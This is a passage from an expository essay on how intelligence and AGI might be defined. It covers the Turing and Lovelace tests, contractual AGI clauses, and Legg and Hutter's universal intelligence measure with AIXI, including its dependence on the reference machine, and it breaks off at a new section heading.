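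Even as a measure of humanlikeness, the Turing test would be a strange definition of intelligence, because people can fail it. The people who played against GPT-4.5 prompted to adopt a persona convinced the interrogator that they were human only 27% of the time, so they would have failed if a player had to win half its games to count as intelligent.

Success in text also did not guarantee success in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the best system for a human 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real speakers. The systems tested included GPT-4o, which was no longer a leading model, so newer models may do better.

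### Block's table of conversations

In 1981, long before any machine passed the Turing test, Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that passing would not be enough to show intelligence. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so programmers could in principle store a sensible reply to everything an interrogator might type, given everything typed before. A machine could then pass by looking up the conversation so far and printing the stored reply, yet Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

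To estimate roughly how large the table would be, suppose the interrogator chooses from just 1,000 possible remarks at each turn. The five-minute conversations in Jones and Bergen's trial had a median of eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator, which allows 1,000⁴, or a trillion, conversations. A few large hard drives could hold the replies, though no team could write them. The 15-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, about 11 of them from the interrogator, so the table would need 10³³ replies, far more than any computer can store. An hour at the same pace would require 10¹³² replies, vastly more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

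GPT-5 therefore cannot have won its 15-minute games by using a table like Block's. Block knew that nobody could build such a table for a long conversation, but he was asking what "intelligent" means, and an imaginary machine is enough for that. If anything that passes the test is intelligent by definition, then the table is intelligent too.

A limit on memory would exclude the table. In the late 1990s Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed something similar, which Sanghi and Dowe quote: a machine should pass the Turing test and also have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain". This seems to me a good repair, but adopting it means conceding part of Block's point, because the examiner then has to look inside the machine as well as at what it types.

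### Questions that need a human life

Robert French made the opposite complaint in a 1990 paper, *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only things that fly. Its philosophers decide that something can fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail. The test detects only seagull-like flight, and French thought Turing's test likewise detects only human-like intelligence.

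To show that a machine would fail, French proposed questions about associations that people pick up without noticing. An interrogator might ask each witness to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal or a pen as a weapon. The interrogator would put the same questions to a group of people beforehand and see which witness gave answers like theirs. French argued that the answers depend on many experiences of living in a human body and culture, so only something that had experienced the world as we do could pass.

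If he was right, a definition based on an unrestricted Turing test excludes every machine that has not lived something like a human life, however intelligent it is. It also excludes an intelligent extraterrestrial.

Language models have made his premise less convincing. People have written a great deal about breakfast cereals and being in love, and a model can learn many of our associations from that text. In Jones and Bergen's trial, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested a language model in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The model met the passing criterion they had set in advance. Judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. But with only 36 games, the 95% margin of error is wide enough that correct verdicts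 could outnumber wrong ones by 36 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence that Finns can't tell the model from a person.

None of these trials used French's method of collecting human ratings first. With enough questions, an interrogator using it could probably detect small differences between a model's associations and the average person's. The method would also flag people with unusual associations, such as someone from a country without breakfast cereal. In Jones and Bergen's trial, interrogators who typed something strange, such as nonsense words, were among the most accurate. However, few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

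### The Lovelace tests

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything. In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. To pass, a machine must produce something, such as a story or a piece of music, that it was not engineered to produce. The output must not be a hardware fluke. The designers must also be unable to explain how their original code led to it, as meghan elizabeth writes in *The Lovelace Test Is Better Than the Turing Test At Detecting AI*.

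Whether anything can pass depends on what counts as an explanation. Designers with a full record of the computation could, given enough time, trace every step that led to the output. If that counts as an explanation, no ordinary digital computer can pass. If an explanation has to be something a person can follow, nobody can fully explain why a large language model produced one word rather than another, and a dull limerick might be enough to pass. The result also depends as much on the designers as on the machine, because a program that passes could later fail if its designers had better debugging software.

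Mark Riedl's *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) dropped the condition about explanation. A human evaluator asks for a particular kind of work and sets constraints on it. One of Riedl's examples is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is a valid story that meets the constraints. A second person, the referee, rejects any request that would be unrealistic for an average human. Evaluators can score the machine by making the constraints harder until it fails.

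The referee rules out unsolvable tasks, such as writing a story that is both ten words long and a thousand words long. However, the test can't measure any ability beyond an average person's. Current chatbots easily write stories about talking cats, so a definition based on this test would now have to rely on its harder rounds.

### A forecast and a contract

Forecasts and contracts that refer to AGI need a way to decide whether it has arrived. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users predict when the first "weakly general AI" will be announced. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, do well on a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play.

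The Loebner contest no longer exists. Because the criterion refers only to a *type* of test, somebody could still run one, but there are no official judges to confirm a pass. Jones and Bergen's trial may or may not count, since the contest used experts and they used students and online participants. The SAT criterion allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, but data drawn from much of the public internet very probably contains more. A model trained on that data could get every question right and still not meet the criterion. Since the system has to satisfy all four criteria, any one of them can prevent a positive result, as with the "pass all 100 tasks" rule.

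OpenAI and Microsoft had more at stake, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to expire when AGI arrived. Under the $100 billion profit threshold that the press reported in 2024, whether a machine counted as AGI would have depended partly on OpenAI's prices, and one that did everyone's work for free would not have qualified.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The decision no longer rested with OpenAI, which stood to gain from it, but it still depended on the panel's judgement. The verdict also became less important, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first,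 according to the statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in his blog's history of the clause.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026, also quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI may now offer all its services through any cloud provider. In October, Microsoft had said that its exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface would last until AGI. The companies negotiated an end to that exclusivity without having to decide whether AGI had arrived.

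### Correcting a test or moving the goalposts

People who replace a test after a machine passes it are often accused of moving the goalposts. When Jones and Bergen's preprint appeared, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Large language models pass the Turing test*, wanted AI to meet further conditions before anyone said it had passed. Adding conditions could be an excuse, but if a test is only evidence of intelligence, finding a way to pass it without intelligence is a good reason to change it.

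An objection to a test deserves more suspicion if it first appears after a machine has passed. Block described his table more than 40 years before GPT-4.5 passed, so he could not have invented it to avoid that result. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a similar problem in machine-learning research, where exploratory findings gradually come to be presented as predictions made from the start. Scientists deal with this by registering their hypotheses in advance. Jones and Bergen did so for the 15-minute replication, which they ran to answer the concern that five minutes was too short, and the models passed.

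A critic who dismisses a machine's success on a test should be able to name other tasks it will fail. Deep Blue couldn't play draughts, and the IQ program couldn't pick the odd one out from a list of vegetables. These failures are easy to check, and they explain why the original test was misleading. If the critic says only that the machine doesn't *really* understand, and can't name a task that would reveal this, no new test will settle the matter either.

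The new test should have a pass mark that some possible system could reach, and the critic should be willing to apply the same test to people. No human meets the standard of never making a mistake in conversation. The critic should also be willing to correct tests that are too hard. French's seagull example supports making a test fairer to machines, and so does the complaint, mentioned by Jones and Bergen, that the machine in Turing's game has to deceive while the human only has to be honest.

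Enthusiasts can also change the criteria for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 definition sets a threshold, but in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and that people would probably disagree even about the year it arrived. He may well be right about that, but without a threshold, no result can show that a company has failed to reach AGI.

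## What does the universal intelligence measure count as intelligent?

People chose chess, IQ questions and typed conversation as tests of intelligence, and machines could succeed at them for reasons that had little to do with general intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid choosing tests by counting every task that a computer could set. They condensed a collection of informal definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula that gives any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program, a score between 0 and 1.

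### Agents, environments and rewards

In this theory, an *environment* is a process that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's next action from its history of actions, observations and rewards. The measure depends only on behaviour, so an agent is treated here as the same thing as its policy.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is an environment that tosses two coins each turn and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. A more flexible policy keeps count of the results and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

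Another example is a playground slide. When the agent is at the bottom, it can rest for a small reward or climb for none. On the turn after climbing, it slides down and receives 16 times the reward for resting on that turn. All rewards halve each turn. Climbing at every opportunity earns more than five times as much in total as always resting, but an agent that maximizes only its next reward never climbs.

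The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but what earns reward differs between environments. One environment can be a game of chess and another a translation job. The agent can learn the task from the rewards without an explanation, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

The agent's *value* in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Later papers usually allow a reward of up to 1 on every turn and discount it, for example by 5% for each turn of delay, then scale the total to between 0 and 1.

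Legg and Hutter include every *computable* environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a program can calculate. This excludes undecidable tasks, because no program could compute the correct rewards for answers to arbitrary halting questions. But it leaves in intractable tasks. For example, a simple program can multiply two large random primes and reward the agent for recovering them from the product. The measure also includes traps, as well as environments that give no reward no matter what the agent does.

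### Weighting environments by simplicity

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but its next value is 58. We prefer 10 because "add two each time" is simpler.

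Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by answering yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering yes, but a yes to that question makes the questioner pull out a gun and shoot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still want the sensible player to score higher on average, and their weighting achieves this if the game without the gun is simpler than the game with it.

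They measure the simplicity of something by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The length depends on which machine runs the program, so they fix a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine that can imitate any other computer.

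If *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment *μ*, its weight is 2 to the power −*K*(*μ*), so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of a policy *π* is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the policy's value in *μ* and the sum covers every computable environment.

The formula settles three of the five choices involved in any task-based definition. The task class is the set of computable environments, the task distribution is based on the complexity of those environments, and the success criterion is expected reward. Legg and Hutter set no pass mark, so they can rank agents but don't say which of them are generally intelligent. They also set no resource budget, so an agent may compute for any length of time between turns.

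Legg and Hutter compare a few simple agents to show that the ranking makes sense. A random agent scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity. Deep Blue also scores low, since it can only play chess and chess has little weight in the measure. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, should score higher than both. These arguments are informal, and Legg and Hutter don't claim to know where humans would rank. They suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

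Some critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but not the appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, explains that short programs deserve more weight when they are answers, as in the number series, but that in this measure the programs are questions. Longer programs can pose harder questions, which arguably ought to count for more.

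### Why every score lies between 0 and 1

No value exceeds 1, so the sum is finite if the weights have a finite total. That total is at most 1 because no valid program on the reference machine is the beginning of another. Suppose we feed the machine the results of coin tosses until they form a program. A given 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, and at most one program can come up, so the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality.

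The coin tosses let us treat each environment's weight as the probability of drawing it. The agent's score is then the reward it can expect when it is placed in an environment drawn at random with these probabilities. If the weights total less than 1, sometimes no environment is drawn and the reward is zero.

A hopeless environment adds zero to every agent's score, so it lowers the best possible score without changing which agent ranks first, just as impossible tasks do in a finite list. Another environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call these environments "hell" and "heaven" and use them to show that every score is strictly between 0 and 1. If each had a 3-bit program, for example, no policy could score below 0.125 or above 0.875.

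The highest score belongs to *AIXI*, an ideal agent that Hutter defined several years before the measure. AIXI starts with the same weights on environments that the measure uses and updates them by the rules of probability, so environments that predicted its experiences well gain weight. On each turn, it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Because the measure scores agents by their expected reward under the same starting weights, AIXI has the maximum score by construction.

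Nobody can run AIXI or calculate a score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. Suppose a program could calculate it. We could then write another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that second program would be far shorter than a million bits, and it would be a description of the string it printed, so the string's complexity could not exceed a million bits.

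Gold and Putnam studied programs that may revise their guesses as long as the guesses eventually settle. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no such program can compute AIXI's policy, although one can compute a policy whose value is as close to AIXI's as we like.

Any single environment with a complexity above 100 bits has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰. One hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, which is too short for a chess opponent written in an ordinary programming language. Almost any task that people would recognise as a test of intelligence therefore adds practically nothing to an agent's score on its own.

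Complex environments can still matter collectively. If a reference machine accepts only programs beginning with 100 zeros and otherwise works normally, every environment has a complexity above 100, but all the weights shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of agents does not change. Hibbard observes that, on any reference machine, finitely many environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score, though the number depends on the machine. He adds that a few lucky early actions in simple environments may count for more than good decisions in very difficult ones.

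### A lookup table that scores almost as high as AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that a lookup table can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. The table stores what AIXI would do in every possible situation during its first *k* turns, and afterwards the agent repeats one action forever. The two policies collect the same expected reward for *k* turns, so their scores can differ only by the discounted value of later rewards.

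With a discount of 5% per turn, everything after turn 135 is worth less than 0.001 of the total, so a table covering 135 turns scores within 0.001 of AIXI. Even if the environment could send only two signals on each turn, the table would need about 4 × 10⁴⁰ entries, far more than any computer can store. We also couldn't work out all its entries, because AIXI is incomputable, but a correct table still exists. Legg and Hutter's original version has no discounting, but the argument still works because AIXI's expected rewards add up to at most 1, so only a tiny part of them can come after a sufficiently late turn.

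Block made the same objection to the Turing test, and Legg and Hutter anticipated it. To them, it doesn't matter whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. For the same reason, they leave resource limits out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent.

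Their answer is consistent, and the table's score is justified for the first 135 turns, since the table contains everything AIXI would do in response to what it learned. From turn 136 on, the table responds to nothing and can never learn again, but it still has almost the highest possible score because the measure gives little weight to later turns. With a longer horizon, a larger table could score just as well.

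### Why the choice of reference machine matters

If a program of *c* bits lets one machine imitate another, every environment's complexity on the first machine is at most *c* bits greater than on the second. This limit is the same for all environments, however complex, but it still allows large differences in weight. Adding *c* bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 2ᶜ, which is 1,024 when *c* is only 10.

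Legg and Hutter warned that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Hibbard proved that the choice of machine must be restricted, because for any environment he could construct a machine that gives that environment half of all the weight.

To favour chess, for example, he could make the one-bit program "1" run a particular chess opponent. All the ordinary programs would still work, but only with 11 zeros in front of them, which gives them a combined weight of less than 0.001. Every other program would run forever. If a win gives a reward of 1 and Deep Blue always beats this opponent, Deep Blue scores at least 0.5 and no agent can reach 0.501, so the universal measure is effectively a chess test again.

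Leike and Hutter go further by allowing a single environment to have more than half the weight. They accept any weighting in which every environment has a positive weight, the total is at most 1, and a program can approximate the weights from below. In their simplest example, an environment with a weight of 0.999 offers one choice, on the first turn. Action *α* leads to full reward forever, and action *β* to zero reward forever. The remaining 0.001 is divided among all environments according to the ordinary weighting.

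| First action | From the special environment | From the ordinary lottery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α* | 0.999 | Between 0 and 0.001 | Above 0.999 |
| *β* | 0 | Between 0 and 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

A brilliant learner that happens to start with *β* scores below 0.001. If *α* is "do nothing", an agent that never does anything scores above 0.999. Leike and Hutter apply the same construction to AIXI. If AIXI was built for another reference machine, we can find its first action, make that the bad choice, and push its score as close to zero as we like while other agents score close to 1.

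On this machine, no policy with a definite first action scores between 0.001 and 0.999, but Leike points out in his thesis that policies that act at random can. An agent that chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin scores between 0.4995 and 0.5005. With a biased coin, the score is roughly the probability of *α*, so it measures little more than the coin's bias.

### The dogmatic prior

A bad choice of machine can also affect how AIXI behaves, because the machine determines AIXI's initial weights, which statisticians call a *prior*. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow almost any policy we choose, including doing nothing.

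Suppose we want AIXI to do nothing. We define a punishing environment that gives the same observations and rewards as the ordinary lottery as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets zero reward forever. We give the punishing environment 1,000 times as much weight as the ordinary lottery.

While AIXI does nothing, it would have the same experiences under both possibilities, so no observation can change the odds of 1,000 to 1. If it acts, it has a chance of 1,000 in 1,001 of receiving no reward from then on. Even if the ordinary lottery gave the maximum reward of 1, the expected reward from acting would be only 1/1,001, just under 0.001. AIXI therefore does nothing whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.001 from doing nothing. In the $10 note game, this prior would make the version with the gun far more probable than the version without it.

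AIXI calculates correctly given its prior, but it never gets the evidence it would need to correct that prior, because it would have to risk the punishment. By lowering the threshold below 0.001, we can make AIXI follow the chosen policy for as many turns as we like. Discounting makes later turns unimportant, so AIXI's value gets as close as we like to the chosen policy's value in *every* environment.

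Two consequences for the intelligence score follow. We could choose a policy that scores close to the minimum on the ordinary machine, since a lookup table can approximate the worst policy as well as the best. An AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior would then also score close to the minimum. Or we could use the dogmatic machine for the measure as well. AIXI then has the maximum score by definition, and the policy it imitates comes arbitrarily close. For a suitable machine, that policy is "do nothing". (This second result doesn't mean that doing nothing scores close to 1, because the dogmatic prior can also lower the maximum.)

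The failures can occur in ordinary tasks. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 otherwise. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI to a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, although random guessing would get half of them right. Leike and Hutter note that an AIXI that maximizes only its next reward avoids this failure, because the prospect of later punishment can't influence it.

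Pure prediction is much less sensitive to the machine. Ray Solomonoff's method, which AIXI extends, predicts a sequence by weighting possible explanations by their simplicity. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of mistakes the method makes. A predictor sees the next bit even when it guesses wrong, but an agent doesn't see what would have happened if it had acted differently.

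### Indifference and unprovability

The "indifference prior" applies to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of turns, such as 100. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which every program begins with 100 extra bits, one for each turn. If the agent has two possible actions, a 1 swaps its action for the other and a 0 leaves it unchanged. All combinations of the extra bits are equally likely, so the environment in effect receives random actions whatever the agent does. Every policy, including AIXI and doing nothing, therefore gets the same intelligence score.

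Hutter's AIXI*tl*, a computable substitute for AIXI that limits computing time and program length, can fail in another way. Before using a program, it searches for a formal proof that the program doesn't overestimate its own future rewards. Leike constructs a reference machine that behaves exactly like the ordinary one but also keeps searching for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. If it found one, it would produce an impossibly high reward.

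Assuming arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and every environment gives the same rewards as before. But proving that a program's estimates are safe would require proving that the search never succeeds, and Gödel showed that these axioms cannot prove their own consistency. AIXI*tl* therefore approves no programs, however large its limits are, and never acts.

### The search for a natural machine

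Nobody would choose one of these machines by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors unnatural. An obvious fix is to require a natural machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by counting its states and symbols. A strict limit might exclude machines with a policy or a chess opponent built in, but several small machines could meet it, and the choice among them could still change which agents count as intelligent.

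Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, looked for a way to choose the computer that didn't depend on anyone's taste. He reasoned that an unnatural computer should be hard for others to emulate. In the process he studied, a computer reads random bits until they make it emulate a second computer, which reads random bits until it emulates a third, and so on. If this process settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent on each computer would be a natural weight for averaging over all of them. Müller proved that no such pattern exists for the set of all computers. One can exist for some restricted sets, but then somebody has to choose the set.

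The problem of finding natural machines is still open, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes its own answer as partial. If a class of machines has properties desirable for prediction, belonging to that class must restrict the weights a machine can assign.

Symmetry is another possible requirement. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) shows that certain symmetries in Kolmogorov complexity produce symmetries in the intelligence score. Suppose every environment had an equally weighted mirror image that gave high rewards where the original gave low ones. An agent that ignored its rewards and observations would then do as badly in one as it did well in the other, so its overall score would be middling.

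This would rule out the machine on which doing nothing scores above 0.999, but it isn't enough. If we split the weight of 0.999 equally between the special environment and its mirror image, every policy scores between 0.4995 and 0.5005, so doing nothing is again within 0.001 of the maximum.

### Do short translators help?

Another proposal is to pick an ordinary machine and accept others only if short programs can translate between them in both directions. A machine that makes strange environments look simple would presumably need a long translator. Leike and Hutter list upper bounds on the translators for their own bad machines, which make it possible to test the idea. Here are some examples:

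| Bad machine | Bits needed to run the ordinary machine on it |
|---|---|
| Indifference prior, 100 turns | 100 |
| Dogmatic prior, threshold 0.1 | 4 |
| Dogmatic prior, threshold 0.001 | 10 |
| Dogmatic prior, threshold 0.000001 | 20 |

A limit of 50 bits would exclude this indifference prior but none of the three dogmatic ones. To exclude the dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.001, the limit would have to be below 10 bits, little more than one character of text. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another would exceed that limit, since it usually takes hundreds or thousands of bits.

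In the other direction, the translator has to describe the ordinary machine, the chosen policy and the threshold. This requirement could exclude a dogma that needs a complicated policy. But "do nothing" is one of the shortest policies to describe, and a threshold of 0.001 is also short, so the requirement is least effective against a dogma that prescribes doing nothing, which is the most embarrassing case. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that somebody still has to choose the ordinary machine to which the others are compared.

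### Replacing the weights

Hibbard considered a finite version of the measure, in which every environment is a machine with a limited number of states. He first gave equal weight to all machines of the same size and assumed that none of them ever returns to an earlier state. He proved that every agent then gets the same score, which is 0.5 if the possible rewards are 0 and 1, because the past gives no information about the future in such a collection. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems. When critics cited the original theorem, Legg and Hutter had replied that it doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight all environments equally.

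Hibbard proposes writing environments as programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum stops one very short program from dominating the score. The maximum leaves a finite number of environments, so complex ones can have as much weight as simple ones, or more. This avoids the worst constructions, but the result still depends on the language and the length limits. Hibbard accepts this, and wants the weights to reflect the physical world in which we formed our idea of intelligence.

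*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares two agents by holding an election among environments instead of using numerical weights. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. A single environment isn't enough for a sensible comparison, because if a clever agent does well there, another agent could get the same reward by repeating the same list of actions while ignoring everything it observes.

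The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with finitely many voters, any voting rule that meets two reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, and its result between two options must depend only on how voters rank those two. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet both conditions without a dictator. Each of these rules corresponds to a *free ultrafilter*, a mathematical object that determines which sets of voters are large enough to win.

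In Legg and Hutter's measure, a finite number of environments determines nearly the whole result, whereas under Alexander's rules the votes of any finite number of environments make no difference, provided no environment appears more than once in the list of voters. An agent could therefore fail a billion environments that its rival masters and still be ranked as more intelligent. There are also many free ultrafilters to choose from, and nobody can write down a specific one, because every proof that they exist is non-constructive. Alexander uses them to prove general theorems about comparing agents, but they can't be used to decide which of two real systems is more intelligent.

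Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks the whole approach starts from a mistake he calls "computational dualism". He argues that AI researchers separate software from the hardware that runs it, much as Descartes separated the mind from the body. Whether a program succeeds depends on the program, the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and the surroundings in which somebody judges the result. The same program can fail if the hardware or surroundings change. He also argues that a short description need not tell us anything about the world, because complexity depends on how a machine interprets a program.

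The diagnosis fits AIXI well, because AIXI's decisions depend on how its reference machine describes the world. It fits the intelligence measure less well, because a policy already describes behaviour rather than software, and its value in any particular environment is the same on every reference machine. Changing the machine changes only the weights given to environments, and we would still have to choose those weights if we described the body and the surroundings in full detail.

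Bennett's alternative needs no weights. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some others. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as a chess computer and a robot that can only clean floors. His standard for AGI is adapting at least as generally as a human scientist. He also questions whether simplicity is the best guide to learning. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the least restrictive hypothesis that fitted the data, rather than the simplest, improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110% to 500%.

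### What a fixed machine still provides

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, which depends on the choice of reference machine. Combining their results with Hibbard's shows the extent of this dependence. For any two deterministic policies that act differently after the same history, some environment leads both to that point and then rewards only the first policy's choice. Hibbard's construction can produce a reference machine that gives this environment half the weight, so that the first policy scores higher. Another machine does the same for the second policy. Without some restriction on the machine, we can't use the measure to establish that a good learner is more intelligent than an agent that does nothing.

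Once we fix the reference machine, the measure ranks every pair of policies, including ties, and gives a precise upper limit that theorists can use in proofs. Some results also hold for every reference machine. For example, as AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's future rewards converges to the truth, even with a dogmatic prior. But AIXI may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take. Leike proves that Thompson sampling overcomes this in the long run. In this method, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. An agent that explores this way can still walk into traps.

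Recent work has extended the theory without removing its dependence on the reference machine. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with more general preferences over histories, but still defines AIXI by a universal weighting of environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its prior is badly chosen.

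*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence. Although neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, the paper suggests that universal intelligence is a continuous score that in principle improves with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms. However, the score can improve on one reference machine and not on another. If a translator between the machines takes *c* bits, a score on the first guarantees only 1/2ᶜ of that score on the second. With 10 bits, a score of 0.9 on one machine guarantees only about 0.0009 on the other.

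## Can a definition demand success in every environment?

A definition that required success in *every* environment would need no weights, so nobody would have to choose a reference machine. Whether any system could meet it depends on what counts as success and on whether the system has to act or only predict, because a wrong action can do lasting damage.

### When every pattern counts equally

Suppose a learner sees three objects, each labelled 0 or 1, and has to guess the label of a fourth. If the first three labels are all 1, the full sequence is either 1111 or 1110. A learner that expects the pattern to continue is right only in the first case, and one that expects it to break is right only in the second. If both cases count equally, each learner is right half the time, the same as guessing by coin toss.

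If each of ten unseen objects has one of two labels, 1,024 labellings are possible. Whatever the learner guesses, one labelling agrees with all ten guesses, ten agree with nine, 45 agree with eight, and so on, so every learner averages five correct guesses. This is a small case of David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Impossibility Results in AI* that all methods of induction perform equally well if every induction problem is equally likely. A definition that required better-than-chance guesses on average over all labellings would therefore exclude every possible learner, while one that required only average performance would include a learner that guesses by flipping a coin.

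The usual reply is that the real world is not a uniform draw from all possible labellings. In such a draw, almost every labelling is noise. Fewer than one in 1,000 labellings of a large set have a description at least 11 bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. Photographs, tide tables and English sentences all compress far more than that, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a learner that looks for patterns in them to perform only at chance.

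This reply rejects equal weights without establishing which patterns should count instead. Our evidence that the world is regular comes from the past, and someone who gives equal weight to every possible future won't accept the past as evidence about what comes next. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and hurt in others. Anyone who defines intelligence can at least state the assumption they are making. One of the broadest is that the data follow some pattern that a computer program could produce.

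### Putnam's contrarian sequence

In 1963 Putnam proved that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s, even if it may make mistakes at first and its probabilities only have to converge on the correct next bits. He was arguing against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, from whom Wang took his criteria for a good definition.

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. It starts with any program that reads the sequence so far and outputs a probability for each possible next bit. At each step, we run this predictor and add a bit to which it gave a probability of 50% or less. A program can carry out these steps, so the resulting sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives more than 50% to the actual next bit, however much of the sequence it reads.

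For example, a simple predictor might estimate the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. At the start this is 1/2, a tie, and we can settle ties by writing 0. The estimate then drops to 1/3, so we write 1, which brings it back to 1/2, so we write 0 again. Continuing this way gives the contrarian sequence 010101..., which is an easy pattern to spot. We could easily improve the predictor so that it detected alternation, but the improved version would have a contrarian sequence of its own.

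An incomputable predictor can succeed by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all computable predictors and shifting weight towards those that do well. A predictor's loss on each bit is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave that bit. If a computable predictor starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the average's total loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than 10 bits, even over an endless sequence. But no program can calculate the average, because any program that lists all the computable predictors also lists some that never answer.

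Solomonoff's method, in the form that Leonid Levin made rigorous, uses a wider class that a program can list. This lets a program approximate the method's predictions, though it can never compute how close the approximation is. Sterkenburg explains that this doesn't help, because anyone who wants an actual prediction has to stop improving the approximation at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the approximation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. The guessing program for the halting problem had the same weakness.

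### The price of a better predictor

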